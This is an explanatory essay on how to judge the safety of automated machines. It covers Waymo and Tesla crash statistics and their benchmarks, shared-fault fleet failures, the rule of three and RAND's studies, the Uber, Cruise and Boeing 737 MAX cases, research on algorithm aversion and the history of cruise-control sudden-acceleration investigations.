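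Combining data from several cities can also distort a comparison. Phoenix accounted for 56 percent of Waymo's miles but only 43 percent of the human miles. This difference hardly matters here. If we weight each city's human crash rate by its share of Waymo's miles, we would expect human drivers to have 192 crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

The roads match less closely. Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use freeways, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. They could not match the time of day or the particular streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. The limit is unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe, while dense streets have more crashes per mile. The mismatch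 may make Waymo's crashes look less severe and more frequent compared with those of human drivers.

Waymo did best at avoiding crashes that a driver causes by running into something. Its cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did, and had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes. Crashes at an angle, which are typical of intersections, were 61 percent less frequent. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they did with human-driven cars, but with only 13 such crashes, the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62 percent lower to well over three times as high.

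### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have for years compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, over increasing distances. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than the human benchmark in any of them. This is a weaker claim than doing better in all eleven, because a rare type may have too few crashes to show a difference in either direction. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* listed the headline results, including 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes.

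Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through the end of June 2026, in five areas that now include Atlanta. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. It had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. In Austin, where it has since driven 21 million miles, it reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes. The two unfavorable results in the institute's data, each based on a handful of crashes, have not reappeared in this much larger sample. However, Waymo's figures count crashes with injuries, while the institute counted crashes that people would report to police.

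The size of Waymo's advantage depends on how crash severity is measured. Waymo reports a rate 95 percent below the human one for crashes in which the Waymo car's airbags went off, and 82 percent below for crashes in which any vehicle's did. A car that others often hit from behind will do better on the first measure, because a rear impact is less likely to set off the struck car's airbags.

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to reflect where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet had 3 crashes per million miles, it would look slightly worse than human drivers before the adjustment and much better after it.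 Quartz (2026) described the human drivers in Waymo's comparison as "traveling identical routes", which overstates the match. The adjustment weights parts of a county using yearly averages, so it doesn't account for differences between times such as Tuesday noon and Saturday night.

San Francisco shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. Human drivers there have the lowest injury-crash rate of the four areas in the institute's data, 1.27 per million miles, but the highest of the five in Waymo's, 6.71. Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes, but this explains only a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography, since the institute's benchmark covers the whole urban area and Waymo's concentrates on the busy streets where its cars operate.

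Across all cities combined, the two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 percent. Waymo's page gives 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent, though each rate is about two and a half times the corresponding rate from Teoh and colleagues. The periods differ, so some of this agreement may be luck. But Teoh and colleagues removed some Waymo crashes to match police reporting practice, while Waymo raised the human rates to match its own reporting. Two such different corrections would be unlikely to agree if Waymo's advantage came only from how crashes are counted.

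On 24 September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, assuming one injured person for each crash avoided. Waymo presented the 841 as a minimum, but it is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the roughly 182 injury crashes that happened from the roughly 1,023 that the benchmark predicts. That prediction assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Some correction is needed because Waymo has to report every injury crash, but the size of this one comes from a national estimate. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place and that it can't easily calculate the uncertainty. With no correction, the prediction would be about 696 crashes, the number avoided about 514, and the reduction 74 percent, so Waymo's cars would still be much safer than the average driver.

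Waymo also supplies the crash reports for its side of the comparison. It publishes the identification number of every federal report it uses, so anyone can repeat the count. The agency can investigate a company that leaves something out, and it acted against Cruise for failing to report fully a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report the most trivial contacts. Waymo (2025) mentions this change in the release notes to its published data. A count of minor crashes that spans that date could fall even if the driving didn't improve. The institute's study ended before the change, and companies must still report crashes that involve injuries or airbag deployments.

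### Tow trucks and empty cars

Most companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive, so some comparisons have to be made without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint from November, compares the mix of crashes rather than their rate. It calculates what share of a fleet's crashes are of each type and compares those shares with the ones in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method can cover every company that files federal crash reports, but it can't show whether a fleet crashes more often than human drivers do. If a fleet had 10 crashes per million miles, 2 of them single-vehicle, and human drivers had 4, 1 of them single-vehicle, the fleet would have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes (20 percent against 25) but twice as many of them per mile.

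Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and compared the 828 that fell within the years of the national sample, concentrating on those without a driver on board. A language model sorted the written descriptions into crash types. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between a fifth and a little over half as large, depending on how he defined a reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also underrepresented, though the model's sorting is harder to check for that type. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal because the data include both cars. Sudden braking by driverless cars could produce the same pattern, but Jang saw no sign of it in how the cars were moving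 at impact.

Many crash databases treat a tow as a sign of severity, which is a mistake for driverless cars. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the imbalance, since the driverless car was usually stationary when the other one hit it. An operator sends a tow truck whenever the car can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home. When Jang let any tow qualify a crash as serious, serious reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times the share they do for human drivers, but none remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

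Empty cars bias comparisons of crash severity in favor of driverless cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, while about half of the driverless cars in the crashes Jang compared had nobody. Injuries occurred in 65.6 percent of the human-driven crashes and 28.1 percent of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang kept only the driverless cars with passengers, their share rose to 43.8 percent and the gap fell to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. Jang notes that the correction is imperfect, because a car carrying a passenger may be on a different kind of trip from one driving to its next pickup.

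The same problem affects the institute's finding of 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for it properly, because nobody publishes separate figures for miles driven with and without passengers, but their crash counts allow a rough estimate. Of Waymo's 33 crashes with people in the car, 15 involved an injury or an unknown degree of harm, compared with 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty car. If that share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate would have been nearly 40 percent higher, and its advantage would have been about 74 percent instead of 81.

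Whether to correct for empty seats depends on the question. A comparison of driving skill should include the correction, because an empty seat can reduce injuries without the car driving any better. An estimate of how much harm the fleet does may leave it out, because people who aren't in the car can't be hurt in it. But Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel this benefit if they add to the traffic. Some of the miles they drive empty may be miles that nobody would otherwise have driven.

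Jang's work also raises doubt about every study that relies on written descriptions, because the companies operating the cars write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The language model classified only 7 of them that way from the companies' accounts. Jang thinks the companies' wording influenced the model. The institute's researchers presumably read more carefully, but they used the same kind of account to decide who had hit whom. Jang's result for rear-end crashes is reassuring because it comes from the contact points and agrees with the institute's.

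### Cars that still need a driver

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and chooses lanes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system on, compared with about 0.7 million for the average American driver, and concludes that the system is roughly seven times safer. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, object that this average includes drunk drivers and many old cars without modern safety equipment. They suggest comparing the system with Teslas that people drive manually with the safety features active. The system is about 1.7 times safer than those cars.

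Driverless cars can face the same objection. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested it by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Changing the baseline made little difference to Waymo's advantage but removed most of Tesla's.

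Tesla reports miles per crash, which makes it harder to see how much of the improvement comes from its automated system. The RAVE checklist asks for crashes per mile because miles per crash can mislead, and Waymo uses an example from the checklist to show why. Going from 750,000 miles per crash to 1 million cuts crashes by 25 percent, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts them by half, though both add 250,000 miles. In crashes per million miles, Tesla's figures become about 1.43 for the average driver, 0.33 for a Tesla driven by hand and 0.20 with the system on. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement is therefore present without the system, and comes from the newer car and the people who buy and drive it.

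Even the drop from 0.33 to 0.20 may not be due to the software. Drivers choose when to use the system, and they may prefer easy roads and good weather. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat the figures as only indicative until they know who used the system, where, and how Tesla defined a collision. A person was also watching and could step in, so the figures reflect the driver and the software together. If the driver brakes in time for a cyclist the software missed, Tesla still counts that mile as free of collisions.

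## How much the worst machine failure should count

Crash rates from a few good years show how a machine usually behaves. They may leave out what many people fear most from automation, a single fault that makes thousands of machines fail together. Someone who distrusts the averages for this reason need not be confused about statistics. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every copy of a machine has the same faults, so one fault can strike all of them at once, while people make their mistakes separately.
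2. Such disasters are rare, so a short safety record probably won't contain one.
3. Some losses are permanent, and nobody gets a second try.
4. A strange failure, one that no competent person would commit, may reveal a defect in every copy.
5. A machine's worst failure should therefore count for more than its ordinary record.

The argument leaves open how much more the worst failure should count. Suppose human errors in some activity kill 100 people a year, and a machine's ordinary errors would kill 20. Each year there is also a 1 in 50 chance of a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many copies of the machine fail together. If that failure kills K people, the machine's expected deaths are 20 + K/50 a year, which equals the human total when K is 4,000. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10 instead, the two are equal when K is 800.

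| Yearly chance of a shared failure | Deaths at which machine and people are equal | Chance that ten years pass without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 35% |
| 1 in 50 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 99% |

If the probability is 1 in 50 and K is 8,000, the machine kills 180 people a year on average, nearly twice as many as human operators do. But there is an 82 percent chance that the worst failure won't happen in a given decade, and the machine will then seem to have cut deaths by four-fifths.

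This arithmetic treats 4,000 deaths in one day as no worse than 4,000 spread over fifty years. Anyone who disagrees can give the disaster more weight, for example by counting each of its deaths twice, which lowers the break-even point from 4,000 to 2,000. That preference is defensible, but if K is 3,000, it means keeping the human operators even though they kill more people on average.

### One fault in every copy

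In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California had already barred the cars from its freeways (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026). The company linked the ban to construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

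All 4,488 cars shared these faults, but they did not all fail together, because a closed lane affects only the cars that reach it. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other recall followed one collision, which happened after a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. A fleet fails all at once only if something triggers the fault everywhere at once, such as a bad software update, a cyberattack or a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights.

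A fault shared by all the machines in a fleet does not by itself increase expected harm. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 machines, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing somebody. If they fail independently, they kill one person a year on average, and more than five in a year only about once in 1,700 years. If they always fail together, they kill 1,000 people in one year out of 1,000 and nobody in the others. The average is the same, but the second fleet will have no deaths on its record until all its machines fail at once.

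Human mistakes are less independent than the argument assumes. Drivers in one state learn from the same handbook, get tired at the same hours and drink on the same holidays. When smartphones arrived, millions of drivers acquired the same distraction within a few years. The technicians in a plant follow one written procedure, and if it is wrong, every shift may get it wrong. The human harm rate already includes much of this, though, because it comes from decades of driving, including many holidays. People also vary more than copies of a program do. The Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew landed it safely.

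The number of people a shared failure can kill depends on how fast somebody stops it. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, according to the RAND commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). At that rate, the 100 yearly deaths in the example correspond to 10 billion miles of driving a year. If a robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, replacing those drivers would take 200,000 cars. For a shared failure to kill 4,000 people, one car in 50 would have to kill somebody before the company halted the fleet. That is hard to imagine if the fault appears over several days, but easier to imagine if an attacker takes control of every car in the same minute. A company can reduce the danger by installing each update in a few cars first and by keeping a way to stop the fleet that does not depend on the software driving the cars.

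Shared software also means that one update can fix every car. On 6 November, thirteen days before it filed the recall, Waymo finished updating its cars to handle manual traffic control. No one can correct a bad habit in 4,488 human drivers that quickly. But this is an advantage only if the update works. The Straits Times reported that most of the cars' violations around stopped school buses happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy, and the company was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes.

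### Disasters missing from the record

A clean record does set a limit on how dangerous something can be, and statisticians have a simple rule for calculating it. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so if no events occur in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. A ferry that has made 300 crossings without an accident could still have an accident rate as high as 1 in 100.

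*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the fleet's rate to within 20 percent. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

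Two aerospace papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, had presented the idea almost a quarter of a century earlier. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that the later paper mentioned neither.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 are just short of the 275 million, and there were fatal crashes during those miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) described three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and said the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash was in August, so it falls outside the mileage count. In that crash, a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car*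 (2026).

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is 0.74 per 100 million, somewhat below the human rate. But at the human rate we would expect about three deaths over that distance, so we can conclude almost nothing from the difference. The 95 percent upper bound is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. With two deaths already, Waymo would need to reach a total of about 578 million miles without a third to meet Kalra and Paddock's test. Even then, the national rate is only a rough comparison, because it includes rural highways and motorcycles and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

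Excluding the deaths Waymo did not cause would make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because the human rate includes crashes in which a blameless driver was hit by someone else. Waymo's upper bound under the rule of three would then be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that companies have an incentive to choose favorable baselines, such as counting only crashes in which the vehicle was mostly at fault.

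More common harms provide better evidence. In Los Angeles, Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in 67 million miles, compared with 11 expected of human drivers. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.5 such crashes per 100 million miles, while the human figure is about 16. Across all its cities, Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected under the benchmark. Most fatal crashes begin the same way as serious injury crashes, so a fleet with so few serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones too, unless its crashes are unusually deadly.

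Jonathan Slotkin made a similar case in a *New York Times* essay, when Waymo had driven about 100 million miles. He compared its record to early clinical trial results that persuade researchers to stop the trial because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) found the position compelling but wanted far more evidence. The comparison is also imperfect because a drug stays the same after its trial, while next year's cars will run different software.

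In a message that Jones (2025) quoted in the mailing-list discussion, Lorenzo Strigini accepted RAND's conclusion but pointed out that the inference assumes the system and its use don't change. Koopman noted that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so restarting the count of miles after each one would be too strict, and no fleet would ever finish. But one bad update could make a system with a good record less safe, and no one could detect the problem from the miles driven before it.

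Mileage is particularly weak evidence against a shared failure. If a fault would stop or crash the whole fleet at once, a million cars driving for a day provide barely more evidence about it than a thousand cars do. The number of years in which something could have triggered the fault is a more useful measure. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. If it has had six years without a deadly shared failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly probability is 39 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 50 percent because it is inaccurate for so few trials.) Lowering the bound to 10 percent would take 29 years without such a failure, and lowering it to 2 percent would take about 150.

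A short record cannot rule out a disaster, but the upper bound it gives is not an estimate of the risk. Six years without a catastrophe give the same upper bound, a 39 percent chance per year, for every new technology, including ones that people use while driving. Nobody assumes that each of them is that dangerous. A sensible estimate has to come from studying the design, its past faults and the events that could trigger those faults all at once.

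### The price of waiting

Deaths that human drivers cause while everyone waits for a better machine are as permanent as deaths caused by machines, so permanence favors neither side unless a failure also destroys the means of recovery. A port that has dismissed its last crane operators cannot bring them back the day its automatic cranes stop, and the weeks without cargo should then be counted as harm along with the initial damage. Keeping some trained people and manual controls for a few years may be an inexpensive way to limit that harm. Driverless cars are easier to withdraw while human drivers are still plentiful, as California showed when it ordered Waymo off its freeways.

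Kalra and Groves's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios in detail. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so the cars account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

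Both scenarios use average death rates, so neither includes a year in which one fault shared across the fleet kills thousands. Early release saves 520,000 more lives than waiting. If a shared failure has a yearly probability of 1 in 50, we should expect one in the 50 years, and it would have to kill about that many people to cancel the advantage. Even this toll assumes that waiting until 2040 would have prevented the failure. The possibility of a shared failure is a good reason to limit how fast a fleet grows, but not to keep a safer machine off the road for twenty years.

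The choice of scenarios is easier to attack. RAND's model is based on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving, so an early start makes them better sooner. If companies can learn as much from simulations and supervised tests, waiting for a better car might take three years instead of twenty, and far fewer people might die in the meantime. The 10 percent margin is also a weak point. By Kalra and Paddock's own figures, it would take billions of miles of driving to confirm so small an advantage in deaths, so regulators might mistakenly approve a car that was 10 percent worse instead of 10 percent safer.

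Kalra also conceded that a bad crash might provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, "resulting in potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right moment was probably somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect. On this view a machine's worst failure should count for more than the deaths it causes, because it may also cost the lives that later machines would have saved. That is a prediction about the public, and it gives a company a strong reason for caution. It is a weaker reason for the public itself, which could simply decide not to overreact. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, when the study came out. RAND says that neither he nor his employers had any influence on it.)

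### What one failure shows about a fleet

When a human driver kills somebody, we learn something about that driver but very little about other drivers, whereas a fault that causes a machine to kill somebody may exist in every copy. How much we learn from one machine failure depends on how many machines share the fault and how often the conditions that triggered it will recur.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements when predicting where she would go. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. People cross roads that way every day,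 and all of Uber's test cars ran the software, so the crash was strong evidence against the safety of the whole fleet.

The death involving Uber's test car was also statistical evidence. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles. Over 3 million miles, a fleet as safe as the average human driver would have about a 3 percent chance of a death. This figure slightly overstates the case against Uber, because several companies were testing cars and whichever had the first death would have drawn attention. Still, a single death so early can be considerable evidence of a high death rate.

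The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 revealed more about a particular defect than about how often the cars crash. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi braked, but ran into her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, since any of them might have done the same. The crash showed that the cars could worsen injuries after a collision, but not that they collided more often than human drivers.

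Teoh and colleagues observe that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programs, although they may not represent driverless cars in general. They are even weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which run different software. For the same reason, Waymo's good record is weak evidence about the safety of its rivals.

The authorities reacted too little to a single failure of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and it pushed the nose down repeatedly when that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS contributed to crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, use the case to warn against what aviation engineers call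 tombstone design, in which designers ignore a defect until it kills somebody.

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months later. The agency's estimate implied that similar crashes were likely without a fix. Every MAX had the same program, MCAS, and sensors fail regularly. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so pilots across the fleet had the same gap in their knowledge.

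A strange failure is a good reason to search for a defect, but a poor guide to how well the machine performs otherwise. If a person drove past a row of cones into a closed lane, we would suspect alcohol or bad eyesight and expect them to drive badly elsewhere too, because people's abilities tend to be correlated. This is often not true of machines. A car that fails to recognize a construction zone may still handle intersections much better than a person does, and we can only find out by measuring its performance there.

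### Ten thousand children

A failure sometimes matters because it is part of a pattern. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that all American cars become autonomous overnight and that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims, however, are children in school crosswalks, killed by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that reducing total harm isn't enough. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots".

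The example does not justify bringing back the human drivers, because 30,000 more people would die each year. But a third option is to fix the machines. If all the deaths happen in the same way, engineers know exactly what to fix, and leaving it unfixed would be inexcusable. A concentrated harm can therefore deserve more attention than a scattered one of the same size, whether or not a child's death is worse than an adult's.

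Koopman also objects on grounds of fairness. If wealthy robotaxi passengers faced no risk while the risk to pedestrians tripled, total harm might fall, but pedestrians would bear the added risk for the passengers' benefit. Expected harm, as a single sum, does not show how risk is distributed. Waymo's record so far shows a lower risk to pedestrians, with seven pedestrian injury crashes compared with the 93 expected from the human benchmark.

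He proposes a set of minimum requirements in place of a single total. A fleet should do no more harm overall than comparable human drivers, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, and have no unresolved defects serious enough for a recall. A fleet that failed any one of these would be unacceptable, however well it did on the others. Applying this rule to a whole fleet could lead to more crashes. Waymo's fault with closed freeway lanes would have taken every car off city streets too, leaving their passengers to human drivers, who crash more. California's order was better aimed because it kept the cars off the freeways but let them drive elsewhere.

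### Watching a machine err

People tend to generalize from a machine's mistakes even when they have better evidence. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave participants forecasting tasks, such as predicting from application data how well MBA students would do. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts, including its errors, while others saw only human forecasts or none. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model or on a person. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

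This was clearly a mistake, because the bonus depended on accuracy and the model was more accurate. But its errors were ordinary wrong guesses that could not cause a disaster. The experiment explains why a single robotaxi crash can outweigh millions of safe miles in people's minds, but it doesn't show that people are wrong to worry about shared failures.

Later experiments support the central finding but narrow it. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol, 2017) found that after bad advice, people cut their reliance on an automated adviser more than on a human one. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found no general dislike of machines, since people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Watch Me Improve* (Benedikt Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human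 and algorithmic advisers when both were unfamiliar. A difference appeared once people were familiar with advisers that made errors, and it went away when the adviser showed that it could learn. Responding to learning in this way is reasonable if the learning is real. If a company can show that it has removed a fault from every car, people have reason to worry less about the crash that revealed it.

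Blame follows a different pattern. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, participants put more blame on whichever had made it. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) found that participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognized that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

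The Uber crash ended in much the same way. The car's human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her mistake was serious but affected only one car, while all of Uber's self-driving cars ran the software that could not track a woman pushing a bicycle.

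## Cruise control

Like Uber's test car, cruise control needs a person to watch the road, though it is much simpler and drivers have used it for decades. It holds a car at the speed the driver sets by using feedback, which means that it keeps measuring the result of its own action and correcting it. A sensor measures the car's speed, the controller subtracts this from the set speed, and the difference (the error) determines how far the controller opens the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine.

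The simplest controller opens the throttle in proportion to the error. Suppose a car needs 20 percent throttle to hold 60 mph on a level road and 30 percent to hold it on a hill, and the controller adds 5 percentage points for each mph the car falls short. On the hill, the car slows to 58 mph. There the controller adds 10 points, which is enough to stop the car slowing further but not enough to bring it back to 60. To close the gap, the controller also has to add up the error over time:

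throttle = level-road setting + *a* × error + *b* × accumulated error

While the car is below 60 mph, the accumulated error grows and the throttle keeps opening. The car settles at 60 when the error is zero and the accumulated error supplies all 10 extra points. If *b* is too large, the car overshoots and its speed swings up and down.

In many cars of the 1980s and 1990s, cruise control used a vacuum to pull on a small bellows, which opened the throttle. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP99-004* (2000), this could happen only if the driver had switched the system on, the car was going faster than about 25 or 30 mph, and the driver's foot was off the brake. Pressing the brake pedal about a sixteenth of an inch triggered an electrical switch that vented the bellows and released the throttle. Slightly further down, a mechanical valve did the same, even if the electrical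 system had failed.

Adaptive cruise control adds a sensor that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. The system slows the car to keep a gap the driver has selected, such as two seconds (176 feet at 60 mph), and returns to the set speed when the road clears. With either conventional or adaptive cruise control, the driver still has to steer, choose a sensible speed and watch for hazards. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports that the adaptive systems then on sale accepted speeds above the legal limit and needed constant supervision. Some also fail to detect slow or stationary objects, according to *Adaptive Cruise Control Leads to More Accidents, Study Says* (Smith, 2025).

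### Runaway cars

By the late 1980s, thousands of American drivers had complained that their cars had suddenly accelerated from a standstill and that the brakes had not stopped them. Typically the driver had just shifted out of "Park". Cruise control was an obvious possible cause, because it is the only common device that can open the throttle without the driver's foot. NHTSA commissioned a study from a research center in its own department, published as *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989). The study's panel of outside experts included an MIT engine specialist, a psychologist and Raymond Magliozzi, a garage owner with a radio program about cars.

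For cruise control to cause such an incident, several things would have to go wrong at once. It would have to open the throttle in a stationary car, although it normally can't engage below a minimum speed of 25 mph or more. The throttle would have to stay open when the driver pressed the brake, and the brakes would have to fail. All these faults would have to disappear before a mechanic looked at the car. This combination is very unlikely if the faults are independent, but much less so if they have a common cause. Because the mechanical valve needs no electricity, an electrical fault that opens the throttle cannot also disable the valve.

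The researchers ran cruise controls from the Audi 5000, the model with the most notorious record, for several months in a test chamber. They varied the temperature from 0 to 150°F, raised and lowered the supply voltage, and placed a radio transmitter nearby. None of these conditions opened the throttle significantly. Radio interference disturbed the controls, but it almost always closed the throttle, for less than half a second.

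Pollard and Sussman also simulated the worst cruise-control faults they could devise, let each car accelerate for two seconds, and then applied the brakes with 60 pounds of force. The two Audi 5000s stopped within 20 feet of where they had started. A Chevrolet Camaro, which had the most power for its weight of the cars tested, needed 79 feet. In many reported incidents, the car had traveled much farther even though its brakes were in good order. They concluded that in those cases either the driver had not braked properly or cruise control was not to blame.

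Where investigators found no sign of a stuck throttle or a cruise-control fault, they concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both together. This would feel much like what the drivers described, because someone who believes her foot is on the brake will press harder when the car surges, making it go faster. Tomerlin and Vernoy (1990), in *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles*, observed 26 pedal errors in tests with stationary cars, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration. They concluded that such errors were more common than people had assumed.

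Shift-locks provided a test on a much larger scale. A shift-lock prevents the driver from shifting out of "Park" without pressing the brake. It changes nothing in the engine or the cruise control. Complaints of sudden acceleration nevertheless fell sharply in Ford's vehicles, as figures from NHTSA show:

| Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | Without shift-lock | With shift-lock |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Thunderbird and Mercury Cougar | 17.3 | 2.9 |
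| Ford Aerostar | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| Lincoln Town Car | 14.8 | 4.1 |

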